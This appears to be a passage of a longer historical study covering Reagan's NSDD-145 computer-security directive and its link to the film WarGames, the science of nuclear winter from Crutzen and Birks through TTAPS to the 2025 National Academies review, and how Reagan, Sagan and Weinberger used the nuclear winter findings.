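One detail in the note helps Kaplan's case. Its author pointed out that the draft now covered computers as well as telecommunications, and that this "significantly changes the scope" of the policy. So the main addition to the rewritten directive was the subject Reagan is supposed to have asked about. However, the NSA had its own reasons for adding computers, and the note's author called the agency's enlarged role "controversial".

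The officials had settled much of the structure by that September, but they spent another year on the text. Their changes suggest that they were bargaining over who would be in charge. The final version added the secretaries of state and the treasury, and the attorney general, to the draft's four-member steering group, which gave civilian departments more say. It also made the holder of Latham's post chair of the working committee, instead of letting the steering group choose.

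### What the directive ordered

Reagan's directive NSDD-145, *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), ordered federal agencies to secure every system that handled classified information. It also required them to protect, in proportion to the threat, other sensitive government information whose loss could harm national security. The work would start with computers connected to telecommunications, the kind the boy in *WarGames* could reach.

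He divided the new powers among four bodies or officials:

- A steering group of cabinet members and other senior officials, under the national security adviser, would oversee the policy.
- A committee drawn from about twenty departments, agencies and armed services would write the detailed rules. Latham would chair it, and NSA staff would run its office.
- The secretary of defense would be the "executive agent", responsible for putting the rules into effect.
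- The director of the NSA would be the "national manager". He could examine government systems for weaknesses, approve all security standards and equipment, and review what other agencies spent on security.

Reagan's directive is mostly about foreign spies reading information, whereas the boy in *WarGames* endangers the world by making a military computer act. The declassified text never mentions nuclear weapons, but it does cover "unauthorized electronic access", which is what the boy achieves, and it lists terrorists and criminals as possible intruders.

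The text of the directive gives the NSA much less authority than Kaplan describes. He writes that it put the agency in charge of securing all the country's computers, including those of businesses and private citizens. Reagan told officials to encourage, advise and sometimes assist companies, and made the standards legally binding only on federal departments. The NSA could not examine another department's facilities without the approval of that department's head.

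Critics still had reason to worry, because "sensitive" was vague and the NSA's charter limited it to foreign surveillance. The directive required the steering group to identify categories of sensitive information held outside the government. The group later approved a *Policy for Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information* for federal systems, which extended the rules well beyond military secrets.

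### What Congress undid

Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat and a strong defender of civil liberties, led the opposition in the House. Congress passed the Computer Security Act of 1987, and Reagan signed it in January 1988. It made the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency, responsible for setting security standards for unclassified federal computers, with technical advice from the NSA.

Congress objected mainly to who would do the work. *The Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987), testimony on the bill by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that NSDD-145 already addressed much of the bill's underlying purpose. The bill called for standards, research, training and security plans, which the administration could hardly oppose in principle.

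President Bush replaced what remained of the directive on 5 July 1990 with National Security Directive 42, which the National Security Council (1992) treated in a letter as the revised NSDD-145. He kept much of the language about interception and hostile powers but limited the policy to "national security systems". The NSA kept its role in protecting military and intelligence computers but lost its claim to oversee other government computers.

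### Whether the directive needed the film

Specialists had known of the danger for years. In April 1967, shortly before the Defense Department launched the ARPANET, the research network that preceded the internet, Ware warned in a paper that once many people could use a computer from unprotected places, a skilled intruder could get in and move around freely. Lawrence Roberts, the network's chief scientist, begged his superiors not to burden him with security. He said it would be like telling the Wright brothers that their first aeroplane had to carry twenty passengers for fifty miles.

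By the end of Carter's presidency, the NSA had set up a Computer Security Center to test equipment for the whole Defense Department. Its technicians had also found that telephone calls by Carter and his senior ministers, supposedly on secure landlines, passed through microwave links that the Soviets could intercept. Reagan's officials therefore had an organisation, expertise and a directive to build on before he saw the film. Kaplan's own chapter shows that a few well-placed officials had listened to Ware, though in places he writes as if nobody had.

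They had another reason to act after August 1983, when newspapers reported that young hackers from Milwaukee had used home computers and telephone lines to enter dozens of systems, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. A House subcommittee held hearings in September, and its chairman, Dan Glickman, showed a clip from *WarGames* to explain the problem. GAO later told Congress in *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985) that the directive was in line with the main thrust of the subcommittee's recommendations. The administration and Congress would therefore probably have produced some policy on computer security within a few years even without Reagan's question.

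The film could still have affected when the policy came and how much it covered. Many people at the NSA were complacent about Soviet abilities, and its managers were reluctant to fix weaknesses in equipment that foreign governments also used, because the agency exploited those weaknesses itself. Such an organisation would find it hard to ignore a question from the president. If Kaplan's account of the conversation is right, the film alerted Reagan to a problem that specialists had failed to bring to a president's attention for sixteen years. That would be a smaller effect than creating the policy, and a memo from the summer of 1983 that mentioned Reagan's question would make the case for it much stronger.

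### A question that an official could answer

If the story is broadly true, *WarGames* had more effect on policy than *The Day After*, which depressed Reagan but led to no documented decision. Reagan's reported question about *WarGames* was narrow and factual, and Vessey could answer it in a week because one office in the Pentagon already knew the answer. *The Day After* leaves its viewers asking how to prevent a nuclear war, which no general could answer in a week. Reagan also thought he already had the answer, in deterrence, arms cuts and SDI.

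To address the problem of insecure computers, Reagan had only to sign a directive that set up committees and gave new duties to existing officials. He did not have to cancel a missile, persuade an ally, concede anything to Moscow or change his nuclear policy. The officials who advised him also wanted what they recommended. Latham told Vessey how serious the problem was, drafted the solution and became chairman of the committee that carried it out, while the NSA, his former agency, gained authority over other departments. This helps explain why a question about a film could lead to a policy, but it is also a reason to ask whether the film did more than give the NSA an opportunity to expand its authority.

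By Kaplan's account, computer security disappeared from high-level politics for about a dozen years after the quarrel over NSDD-145, and senior officials in the Clinton administration had forgotten the directive or never heard of it. In a 1997 exercise, an NSA team using only equipment that anyone could buy broke into the Defense Department's networks, intercepted and forged emails, and shut down fax lines.

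## How scientists calculated nuclear winter, and how the estimates have changed

Reagan and Gorbachev learned of nuclear winter as a calculation, which other scientists could check and repeatedly did. In 1982 Paul Crutzen and John Birks estimated how much sunlight the smoke of a nuclear war would block. In 1983 five American scientists calculated how cold the ground would get. By the summer of 1986 two others had reduced the predicted cooling to about a third of the earlier estimate. What a politician could reasonably believe about nuclear winter therefore depended a good deal on the year.

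### From burning cities to failed harvests

The flash of heat from a nuclear explosion over a city sets fire to paper, curtains and wood kilometres away. The blast puts out some of these fires and starts others by wrecking buildings and vehicles. If there is enough to burn, the fires can merge into a firestorm, in which a single column of hot air rises quickly and draws in wind from all sides. Incendiary bombs caused a firestorm in Hamburg in July 1943, and the atomic bomb caused one in Hiroshima.

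Burning oil, plastic and wood produces smoke containing soot, which is mostly carbon. SCOPE, an international scientific committee on environmental problems, explained in its 1985 assessment of nuclear war that soot strongly absorbs sunlight. Dust mostly scatters sunlight, and much of the scattered light still reaches the ground, so a tonne of soot darkens the surface far more than a tonne of dust.

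The height of the smoke determines how long it lasts. Rain washes most smoke out of the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, within about a week. Hardly any rain forms in the stratosphere above it, where particles can stay for several years. Smoke that only gets close to the stratosphere may still enter it, because sunlight heats the soot, which warms the air and makes it rise. After the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, one plume rose in this way from 14 to 30 kilometres in about two months, according to the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a scientific review that the US Congress ordered.

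The ground below the smoke cools because the soot absorbs sunlight that would have warmed it, while much of the heat the ground gives off still escapes through the smoke into space. Continental interiors can cool within days, but the oceans store so much heat that their surface cools by only a few degrees. Coasts therefore stay milder than places far inland.

Crops fail with much less cooling than it takes to freeze the land. Carl Sagan, the astronomer who appeared on ABC's panel after *The Day After*, collected some estimates in a *Foreign Affairs* article, *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe* (Sagan, 1983). According to these estimates, an average cooling of 1°C would nearly end wheat growing in Canada, and a cooling of 12 to 15°C would end wheat and maize production in the United States even if the war had left every farm intact. Countries that imported their food would go hungry even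 if they weren't attacked. Japan, for example, bought three-quarters of its food abroad.

### Crutzen and Birks

Before 1982, scientists who studied the long-term effects of nuclear war worried mainly about fallout, dust, and damage to the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. In 1975, the American National Academy of Sciences concluded that the dust would probably not change the climate beyond its normal variation. A few studies in the 1960s had mentioned smoke, but nobody had calculated its effect.

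Crutzen, a Dutch atmospheric chemist working in West Germany, and Birks, an American chemist, were writing about ozone for a special issue of the Swedish journal *Ambio* when they realised that the fires from a nuclear war might matter more. In their article, *Twilight at Noon*, they estimated that a million square kilometres of forest might burn, along with cities, farmland, and oil and gas fields. The smoke would cut noon sunlight at the ground by at least half, and possibly to less than a hundredth of normal. They did not calculate how cold it would get, and because they concentrated on forests, they probably gave too little attention to cities, which contain more of the materials that make black soot. Two years later, in *Atmospheric Effects From Post-Nuclear Fires*, Crutzen, Galbally and Bruhl (1984) made a fuller inventory of the fuel and estimated that the fires could produce more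 than 100 million tonnes of black smoke.

### The TTAPS paper

Richard Turco, Owen Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Sagan, whose initials gave TTAPS its name, were already reassessing the effects of dust when they heard about Crutzen and Birks's work. They had become interested in the subject partly because of Mars, where dust storms warm the air and cool the ground. They added smoke to their calculations and presented the results to almost 100 scientists at a private meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in April 1983. *Science* published the paper on 23 December, nearly eight weeks after they announced the findings to the press.

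Their baseline war used 5,000 megatons, well under half of the two superpowers' total. A megaton is the explosive power of a million tonnes of TNT. In this war 10,400 weapons exploded, and 20 per cent of the explosive power fell on cities and industry.

The team estimated that this war would produce about 225 million tonnes of smoke. According to Sagan's notes on the assumptions, fires in inner cities would cover 12,000 square kilometres and consume 100 kilograms of material per square metre, with 1.1 per cent of it rising as smoke, or about 13 million tonnes. Suburban fires would cover 230,000 square kilometres and consume 15 kilograms per square metre, with 3.6 per cent rising as smoke. That gives about 124 million tonnes, about nine times as much as the inner cities. Forest and grassland fires would supply most of the rest.

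The team used a one-dimensional model, which treats the atmosphere as a single column of air. It calculates how much smoke and dust remain at each height over time, how much sunlight gets through, and how warm each layer becomes. It has no winds to carry smoke sideways or bring mild air in from the sea. The team ran it separately for land and ocean, using the year's average sunlight. In the baseline war, the average inland temperature in the northern hemisphere fell from about 13°C to about −23°C within three weeks and took months to rise above freezing. Daylight dropped to a few per cent of normal.

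The most surprising result was that a simulated war of only 100 megatons, less than 1 per cent of the world's arsenals, froze the land for months, even in summer. In this scenario, 1,000 weapons of 100 kilotons each hit the centres of 100 cities. The team thought there might be a threshold, at roughly 100 million tonnes of smoke, above which the effects quickly became severe.

The small war looked so bad partly because the team assumed that 3.3 per cent of the material burned in the city centres would become smoke high in the atmosphere, three times the share assumed for the baseline war. Both figures were possible, since rain inside a firestorm's cloud might remove most of the smoke or very little of it. But a reader who compared only the megatons would miss this difference between the two wars.

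Sagan acknowledged that the single column was a simplification. He wrote that winds might reduce the cooling by about 30 per cent, for example from 40°C to 30°C, and that he had left this out to give "a small margin of safety". He also left out an effect that would work in the other direction. Warm air above cold air would slow the mixing that brings smoke down to where rain can remove it.

### A worked example

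Scientists measure how much a layer of smoke dims the sun by its optical depth:

optical depth = mass of smoke × area of light blocked per gram ÷ area covered

The share of direct sunlight that gets through is e, about 2.718, raised to the power of minus the optical depth.

The baseline war produces 225 million tonnes of smoke, or 225 trillion grams, and the northern hemisphere covers about 255 trillion square metres. If the smoke spreads evenly over the hemisphere and each gram blocks 5 square metres of sunlight, a round figure for dark smoke, the optical depth is 225 × 5 ÷ 255, or 4.4. The share of direct sunlight that reaches the ground is then e to the power of −4.4, or about 1.2 per cent. The table shows the same calculation for other amounts of smoke.

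| Smoke (million tonnes) | Optical depth | Direct sunlight that gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 450 | 8.8 | 0.015% |
| 225 | 4.4 | 1.2% |
| 150 | 2.9 | 5% |
| 100 | 2.0 | 14% |
| 50 | 1.0 | 38% |
| 5 | 0.1 | 91% |

Halving the smoke from 225 million tonnes lets through about nine times as much light, because light falls exponentially as the mass of smoke increases. Doubling the 225 million tonnes makes little difference to the temperature at first, since the ground has already lost nearly all its direct sunlight. The result is most sensitive to the amount of smoke between about 50 and 150 million tonnes, and several estimates from the 1980s fall in or near that range.

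The calculation leaves out several effects. Some scattered light would also reach the ground, so it would be less dark than the last column suggests. Real smoke would be patchy for the first week or two, letting sunlight through the gaps, and rain would continually remove it. Sunlight would pass through more smoke when the sun was low.

The mass of smoke is the product of four uncertain numbers, which the National Academies list as the area burned, the fuel per square metre, the share of that fuel that burns, and the smoke produced per kilogram burned. If each number were only one and a half times too high, the mass would be five times too high. Correcting it would lower the estimate from 225 million tonnes to 44 million, and raise the share of direct sunlight that gets through the smoke from 1.2 per cent to about 42 per cent.

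Later surveys show how hard it is to estimate the fuel in a city. A 1991 inventory of American cities, cited by the National Academies, found between 14 and 21 kilograms of fuel per square metre. The TTAPS figure of 15 kilograms burned in the suburbs is therefore reasonable. Its 100 kilograms for city centres looks high, although a dense centre holds more fuel than a city's average. The centres produced little of the smoke in the baseline war but all of it in the 100-megaton war, so the more surprising result depends on the weaker fuel estimate. Small and Bush found in 1985 that the team had also overestimated the fuel outside cities, calculating that fires around rural targets would burn 10 to 100 times less than earlier studies had assumed.

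### The reviews of 1985 and "nuclear autumn"

The paper started a fierce debate that lasted for the rest of the decade, according to Johns Hopkins APL's *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (2024), a review of the research. Much of the argument among scientists was about the winds and oceans missing from the paper's model. Three-dimensional models, which divide the whole atmosphere into a grid, could include them.

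The first results seemed to support TTAPS. In *Global atmospheric effects of massive smoke injections from a nuclear war* (1984), Covey, Schneider and Thompson modeled a thick layer of smoke over the northern mid-latitudes and found that temperatures in continental interiors could fall well below freezing within days in any season. But they held the smoke in place for one to three weeks, and real winds and rain would have thinned it.

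The National Research Council, which carries out studies for the American National Academy of Sciences, released its review in December 1984, though the report is dated 1985. The council's baseline was a war of 6,500 megatons that produced 180 million tonnes of smoke, but it considered anything from 20 to 650 million tonnes plausible. It estimated that the baseline war, if fought in summer, could cool the northern continents by about 10 to 25°C. The reviewers saw a "clear possibility" of severe effects over much of the northern temperate zone. They could not be more definite because, by the simple sum above, their range of smoke could produce anything from a dull day to complete darkness.

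SCOPE published its assessment in September 1985, after consulting some 300 scientists from about 30 countries. It considered a war of about 6,000 megatons, half of the two sides' arsenals, and concluded that the effect on the climate depended above all on how many weapons exploded over cities. It estimated that dense patches of smoke in summer could cool the land beneath them by 20 to 40°C within days. In a second volume, on food, SCOPE concluded that more people might die of hunger than from the explosions, many of them in countries that no weapon had hit. Even a cooling of a few degrees in the growing season, together with the collapse of trade, would be enough to cause this.

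Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, two of the three scientists behind the 1984 three-dimensional study, then revised their result. In *Nuclear Winter Reappraised* (*Foreign Affairs*, summer 1986), they reported on a model in which winds moved the smoke, rain removed it, and the oceans warmed the land. With these changes, land in the northern mid-latitudes cooled by an average of about 12°C in July, compared with roughly 36°C in the TTAPS baseline. Winter cooling was much smaller. They wrote that the worst conclusions of the original hypothesis now had a "vanishingly low level of probability", and people began to call the milder version "nuclear autumn".

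The nickname makes the result sound gentler than it was. A 12°C drop in July would cool a city that averages 22°C to 10°C, which is too cold for maize or rice. Thompson and Schneider warned that such a war could still cause mass starvation. They had strong grounds for rejecting the claim that cold and darkness might wipe out the human species, but their result did not refute the forecast of a worldwide food crisis.

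The TTAPS scientists replied in 1990 with *Climate and Smoke*. In it, they gave their 1983 estimates as coolings of 30 to 35°C in continental interiors and described them as first-order. They now expected an average summer cooling of 10 to 20°C in the northern mid-latitudes, with up to 35°C in places. The lower end of the 10 to 20°C range is below Thompson and Schneider's figure, so by 1990 the two groups disagreed more about tone than about average temperatures.

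The next table lists this research alongside the dates when Reagan and Gorbachev spoke about nuclear war or nuclear winter, or made a major proposal.

| Date | What the leader did | What scientists had published |
|---|---|---|
| 10 October 1983 | Reagan watched *The Day After* | Crutzen and Birks on darkness, with no temperatures; TTAPS known only to specialists |
| 16 January 1984 | Reagan warned that a nuclear conflict "could well be mankind's last" | TTAPS, three weeks earlier, with no official review yet |
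| February 1985 | Reagan mentioned nuclear winter in a *New York Times* interview | The National Research Council's review, with a very wide range of smoke |
| 15 January 1986 | Gorbachev proposed to eliminate nuclear weapons by 2000 | SCOPE's assessment, and calculations by Soviet scientists |
| October 1986 | Reagan and Gorbachev met at Reykjavik | Thompson and Schneider's milder estimate, that summer |
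| 2000 | Gorbachev, long out of office, said the models had influenced him | The TTAPS scientists' lower estimates of 1990 |

When Reagan spoke of nuclear winter in February 1985, he could fairly have called it a serious possibility, because the government's scientific advisers had just done so. After the summer of 1986, a leader who said the cold would end human life would have been repeating a claim that climate modellers had largely abandoned.

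### Rutgers and Los Alamos

Research slowed after the Cold War. One partial test came in 1991, when Iraqi troops set fire to hundreds of Kuwaiti oil wells. Sagan warned that the smoke might rise high enough to damage harvests in South Asia, but it stayed in the lower atmosphere and had only regional effects. The fires showed that black smoke does not always rise into the stratosphere, but they could not show what a firestorm would do, because scattered wells produce much less concentrated heat than a burning city.

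In 2007 Alan Robock of Rutgers University and Toon, one of the TTAPS scientists, led new studies using modern climate models. They calculated that a war between India and Pakistan with 100 weapons the size of the Hiroshima bomb could put 5 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere and cool the Earth by a little over 1°C for several years. By the simple sum, 5 million tonnes would block only about 9 per cent of direct sunlight, but the loss would last for years. They calculated a global average cooling of 7 to 8°C for a large war between the United States and Russia that produced 150 million tonnes of soot.

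These figures are in some ways worse than those of the 1980s. The models now include more of the stratosphere, where the soot heats up and rises too high for rain to remove it, so the cooling lasts about a decade rather than months. Robock (2010) wrote in *Nuclear winter* that a regional war could change the climate more than anything in recorded history, and that a war between the United States and Russia could still cause a nuclear winter despite the cuts in their arsenals.

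Scientists at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory disagreed with Robock's group, which had started its simulation with soot already high in the atmosphere. Reisner et al. (2018), in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, simulated the same kind of Indian–Pakistani war but first calculated how the fire would spread and how high its smoke would rise. They found that most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to remove it, and that the cooling was slight, brief, and concentrated around the Arctic.

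Robock, Toon and a colleague objected in 2019 that the Los Alamos team simulated an area with too little to burn and stopped the simulation after 40 minutes, although a city fire could burn for hours. The Los Alamos team stood by its result. The two sides largely agree on what soot would do in the stratosphere, but disagree about how much of it a burning city would send there.

Evidence from real fires is mixed. The National Academies cite an estimate that smoke over Hamburg in 1943 rose 9 to 12 kilometres, close to the stratosphere at that latitude. The fire in Nagasaki covered about a quarter of the area of Hiroshima's, possibly because Nagasaki had less to burn and hills shielded part of the city from the flash. Large wildfires have put smoke into the stratosphere, which supports Robock's view that smoke can get there and rise further. But forests and cities burn differently, and nobody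 has measured the smoke from a burning modern city.

A 2020 study from Lawrence Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, suggests that both groups could be right about different cities. Benjamin Wagman and colleagues found almost no effect on the climate when weak fires lifted smoke only 2 to 4 kilometres, and a larger effect as the fires became more intense. Humidity mattered too, because water vapour gives off heat when it condenses in the rising smoke, and the heat can lift the smoke several kilometres higher. A dense city on a humid day could therefore produce the Rutgers result, and a spread-out city on a dry day the Los Alamos one.

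Critics who take a historical view focus more on who funds the scientists. In the arms control journal article *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, Ross (2025) argues that scientists at universities and civilian agencies have generally found severe effects, while those at weapons laboratories have stressed the uncertainties. Ross also criticizes the laboratories, which have far more money, for not working with the university groups. This pattern is a good reason for shared tests, but it is not evidence of whose fire model is correct, and the Livermore study does not fully fit the pattern.

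### The 2025 review and the United Nations panel

Congress asked for an independent review in its defence legislation for 2021, and the National Academies published it on 25 June 2025. The committee ran no climate models, left out radioactive fallout, and did not side with either Robock's group or Los Alamos. It concluded that scientists understand the climate fairly well but are much less sure how a war would be fought, how cities would burn, and how societies would respond. Because these uncertainties add up, the committee declined to predict the outcome of any particular war.

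The committee's largest scenario uses 2,000 warheads, compared with 10,400 explosions in the TTAPS baseline, and assumes that each side would fire about half of its weapons. The committee also criticised earlier studies for starting with very large wars that no longer match the world's stockpiles. But 2,000 warheads is twice as many as TTAPS used in its 100-megaton war on cities. Smaller arsenals have made the worst cases of 1983 less likely, but city fires still matter, because much would depend on how many of the 2,000 warheads fell on cities.

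The committee mainly recommended that several groups run their models on the same scenarios and compare the results, as climate scientists already do for global warming. It also wanted new measurements of the fuel in cities and the smoke from urban fires, which are the disputed part of the calculation.

The UN General Assembly also set up an independent scientific panel on 24 December 2024 to examine the effects of nuclear war on climate, health, farming and economies, from the first days to decades afterwards. The last UN study of the subject appeared in 1988. The new panel is due to report in 2027, according to *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, a web page from the UN's disarmament office, UNODA. Its chair, the Mexican physicist Ana María Cetto, described its work to diplomats and scientists in April 2026, according to Pugwash's *NPT side event “Effects of a Nuclear War”* (2026).

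## Nuclear winter in Washington

Carl Sagan told the American public about nuclear winter on 30 October 1983 in *Parade*, a magazine that came with Sunday newspapers. Fifteen months later Reagan cited the idea in an interview as a reason for missile defences. Within weeks his Defense Department told Congress that nuclear winter was no reason to change American nuclear policy.

### The launch of October 1983

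On Halloween, the day after the article appeared, Sagan and other scientists presented the findings at a two-day conference in Washington, with Soviet scientists taking part by satellite. According to Fellman, in *'Nuclear Winter' Comes In From The Cold*, Sagan told the audience he wished nuclear winter were "only a ghost story". In a short film he helped make, excerpted in a documentary by Retro Report, he said that most survivors of a nuclear war would starve and that human extinction "would be a real possibility". The historian William Knoblauch writes that Sagan kept up the campaign until mid-1984, with television appearances and a tour of college campuses (Knoblauch (2014), in *H-Diplo Article Review*).

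The conference organisers had hired a public relations agency, Porter & Novelli, in April 1983. *Nuclear Winter: How Much Do We Really Know?*, a hostile 1985 article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, puts the campaign's cost at $100,000. Jack Porter, the agency's chairman, told a science writers' newsletter that the American invasion of Grenada, a few days before the conference, had helped. The military restricted coverage, so reporters came home needing another story.

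A writer in *Reason* objected that the organisers had paid for publicity before other scientists could read the paper in *Science*, and argued that this was more typical of stock-market manipulation or hidden political aims than of honest research. George Rathjens, an arms control specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also thought the scientists had published too early. The timing supports some of this criticism. The organisers hired the agency in the same month that almost 100 scientists met in Cambridge to examine the results, so they were planning publicity before the review had finished.

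But the scientists had not hidden their results from experts, and the government already had similar ones. *Investigating the Climate Impacts of Nuclear War* (Burr, 2024), a collection of declassified documents, describes an internal study that the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory finished in August 1983. The laboratory's scientists calculated that a war with about 6,300 warheads could cut sunlight at the surface of the northern hemisphere by at least 90 per cent and cool continental land by up to 30°C. They stressed how uncertain this was but considered their results in "qualitative accord" with the TTAPS team's.

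Sagan sometimes claimed more than the evidence supported. In his *Foreign Affairs* article that winter, he wrote that a National Academy of Sciences panel had come to similar conclusions, but the panel was still drafting its report. Michael MacCracken, a Livermore climate scientist who reviewed the draft in December 1983, told the panel that its description of the uncertainties was inconsistent and that scientists had "only the very crudest indications" of what would happen to the climate. The report came out a year later, and its finding was more cautious than the one Sagan had reported.

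### Sagan's case for very small arsenals

Sagan thought the findings meant the two superpowers should quickly cut their arsenals below the level at which a war could cause a climatic catastrophe. He counted about 18,000 strategic warheads and wrote that only a small percentage of them could safely remain. *Reason* gives his figure as fewer than 1,000 weapons, and 1,000 is the number used in the smallest war on cities that the TTAPS team modeled.

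He argued that a small nuclear war would almost certainly grow, because commanders would be frightened, short of time and cut off from one another. Planners aimed at factories, refineries, railways and command posts, most of which are in or near cities, even if they might say they did not aim at cities as such. The world had fewer than 2,500 cities with more than 100,000 people, so the superpowers could burn all of them with a fraction of their weapons, even without intending to.

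The weakest part of this argument is the threshold. The result of the 1,000-weapon war depended on the TTAPS team's high estimates for city centres, and because sunlight fades smoothly as smoke increases, there is no obvious point at which an arsenal becomes dangerous. Sagan could answer that policy often needs a definite limit even where no natural one exists, and that uncertainty about the limit is a reason to stay well below it. But that supports smaller arsenals in general more than it supports a particular number.

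Another objection is that the amount of smoke depends on what the weapons hit. Jeremiah Gertler of RAND made this point in a January 1985 paper, which Burr summarises. He suggested that the United States could reduce the risk by avoiding cities that would burn easily and using lower-yield weapons, warheads that explode underground, or neutron bombs, which kill mainly by radiation. *Reason* drew similar conclusions and added that a freeze would be the worst response, because it would preserve the older, larger Soviet weapons most likely to cause a nuclear winter. But changing targets would help only if military targets were far enough from cities and the Soviet Union did the same.

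Very small arsenals could also make each side more anxious about cheating. If each side has 9,000 warheads, 100 hidden ones make little difference, but if each has 500, they amount to a fifth of the other side's force. Gertler also pointed to a problem for NATO, since Europeans who came to believe in nuclear winter would have even more reason to doubt that an American president would use nuclear weapons to defend them. If only one superpower believed in nuclear winter, the other might be more willing to start a war.

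### Officials and the president in 1984

Pentagon specialists had studied the effects of nuclear weapons for almost forty years without noticing what smoke might do to the climate. Defense Secretary Weinberger's adviser on nuclear weapons admitted that the department, and scientists generally, ought to be "a bit chagrined". The Defense Nuclear Agency, which studies weapons effects for the Pentagon, was at first reluctant to pay for a large research programme. In a February 1984 briefing, however, its staff labelled one chart "atmospheric trauma" and saw "serious potential for severe consequences", along with very large uncertainties.

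The TTAPS findings surprised Edward Teller, the physicist who founded Livermore and one of the chief promoters of SDI, and he looked for ways to weaken them. He criticised them in *Nature* in 1984, but even he conceded that nobody had ruled out a nuclear winter.

The earliest record of Reagan discussing nuclear winter dates from 14 February 1984, fifteen weeks after the Washington conference, when Neil Kinnock, the leader of Britain's Labour Party, visited him in the Oval Office. According to the White House's *Summary of President's Meeting with British Opposition Leader Neil Kinnock* (1984), Kinnock said that the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries could lead to the nuclear winter that people were widely discussing. Reagan agreed that one was "theoretically possible" and said he wished Soviet leaders would study the question as carefully as he had.

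The note-taker paraphrased, so "the question" may mean the consequences of nuclear war in general. Reagan's remark suggests he had thought about the subject, but the record does not show who told him about it or what he read. Sagan's publicity may have helped indirectly, since Kinnock mentioned nuclear winter as something already in the news. In the same conversation Reagan said nuclear weapons might have contributed to 38 years of peace, and he rejected unilateral disarmament. He could believe a nuclear winter was possible without changing his mind about deterrence.

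Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth, had asked government scientists to draw up a five-year research plan, and they considered spending $10 million a year. For 1986 the agencies got $2 million in new money on top of the $3.5 million they had already set aside, and they made no commitment for later years. GAO reviewed the research for Congress in March 1986 and called nuclear winter a "plausible theory" with many uncertainties. Keyworth's former office complained that this gave the theory more validity than it deserved and asked GAO to change the tone, but GAO refused.

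### Reagan's interview of 11 February 1985

Reagan spoke publicly about nuclear winter in an Oval Office interview with the *New York Times* a month before arms talks resumed in Geneva. The transcript from the Reagan Library (1985) shows that the reporters had asked him about SDI, not the climate.

One reporter asked whether Reagan would give up SDI if the Soviet Union accepted deep cuts in offensive weapons. Reagan said no, and that he wanted to find out whether a defence was practical. Another asked why a defence should work this time, when offence had always won. Reagan compared a defence to a gas mask. The world had banned poison gas in 1925, but armies had kept their masks in case somebody cheated.

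A reporter then asked whether he wanted to defend the whole population or only the missile sites. Reagan said he wanted a good chance of stopping all or most of the missiles, wherever they were heading. Even an attack on missile sites would kill people elsewhere, he said, and "a great many reputable scientists" were now saying that such a war could have no winner, because it would "wipe out the Earth as we know it". He recalled a nineteenth-century year without a summer, when a volcano changed the weather so much that snow fell in July. If one volcano could do that, he asked, what would a whole nuclear exchange do? He mentioned the nuclear winter scientists had been discussing and said, "It's possible." He concluded that the United States should stop the missiles from reaching any target rather than choose which places to defend.

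Reagan was probably thinking of 1816, the year after the eruption of Tambora in Indonesia. The comparison with nuclear winter is loose, because volcanic particles absorb much less sunlight than soot. But Tambora cooled the world by less than 1°C on average, and famines still followed.

Nuclear winter fits Reagan's argument about missile sites less well, because an attack confined to silos in open farmland would produce much less smoke than burning cities. Within a few sentences, he moved from an attack on missile sites to "a whole nuclear exchange," and only the larger war clearly supports his point.

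People who quote the interview often leave out the question. Burr calls the occasion a press conference and reasonably treats the remark as a sign that Reagan accepted the theory, but does not mention that Reagan was defending SDI. Retro Report's documentary plays a shortened clip of the answer just before a comment on Gorbachev and footage of the two leaders signing the INF Treaty, so viewers could easily conclude that nuclear winter had pushed Reagan towards the treaty.

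Nuclear winter also cannot have given Reagan the idea of missile defence, because he had announced SDI seven months before the *Parade* article. By the time of the interview, nuclear winter had become another argument for a programme he already wanted. In the same interview, he refused to trade that programme for the deep cuts in nuclear weapons that Sagan hoped for.

### The Defense Department's report to Congress

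William Cohen, a Republican senator from Maine, had sponsored a law that required the Secretary of Defense to report on nuclear winter by 1 March 1985. Congress asked for a detailed review of the science, a thorough evaluation of what it meant for nuclear strategy, targeting, arms control and civil defence, and an account of how the department would use the results. Weinberger (1985) responded with a 17-page report, *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate*.

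Weinberger accepted the basic physics. He wrote that temperatures might drop across at least the middle latitudes of the northern hemisphere after a major nuclear war, but that nobody could predict by how much, for how long or where, "even in gross terms". He listed the limits of the TTAPS model and cited Small and Bush's much lower estimate of the smoke from wildfires. He also quoted a Defense Science Board task force, which thought the evidence could exclude neither an outcome with no long-term effects nor one with months of freezing. NBC News had therefore gone too far on 2 March when it reported that the Pentagon had accepted the theory "as valid", since Weinberger had accepted only that it might be right.

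He then wrote that the possibility of climatic effects only strengthened American policy's basic aim of preventing nuclear war. He described deterrence, arms control and SDI as ways of doing this, and concluded that all three "remain fundamentally sound".

- Deterrence. Weinberger argued that new weapons were more accurate and so could be less powerful, which would mean fewer fires. He said the stockpile had shrunk by about 30 per cent in twenty years and its total explosive power by nearly three-quarters. He included the modernisation of nuclear forces here, and wrote that the chance of climatic effects "adds urgency" to it.
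- Arms control. Weinberger repeated the offers that Reagan had made in 1981 and 1982. He warned that the cuts the two sides were likely to agree on soon would not greatly reduce the damage from a large war.
- SDI. Weinberger thought even a single layer of defence might protect the climate more than any cuts Moscow was likely to accept in the near future.

Weinberger was right that modest cuts would not remove the danger. The American offer would have left each side with 5,000 warheads on ballistic missiles, or 10,000 in all, not counting those on bombers. The TTAPS team's main scenario was a war with 10,400 explosions. Sagan proposed far deeper cuts, which Weinberger did not examine.

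Weinberger's claim for SDI is harder to accept, because he gave no estimate of how many warheads a single layer would stop. If the two sides fired 10,400 warheads and their defences stopped nine out of ten, 1,040 would still get through. That is close to Sagan's threshold and could be enough to burn many cities.

His treatment of cities has a similar gap. He wrote that American strategy deliberately avoided targeting the population, but Sagan was concerned about smoke, and a refinery in a city burns the same way whatever the planner intended.

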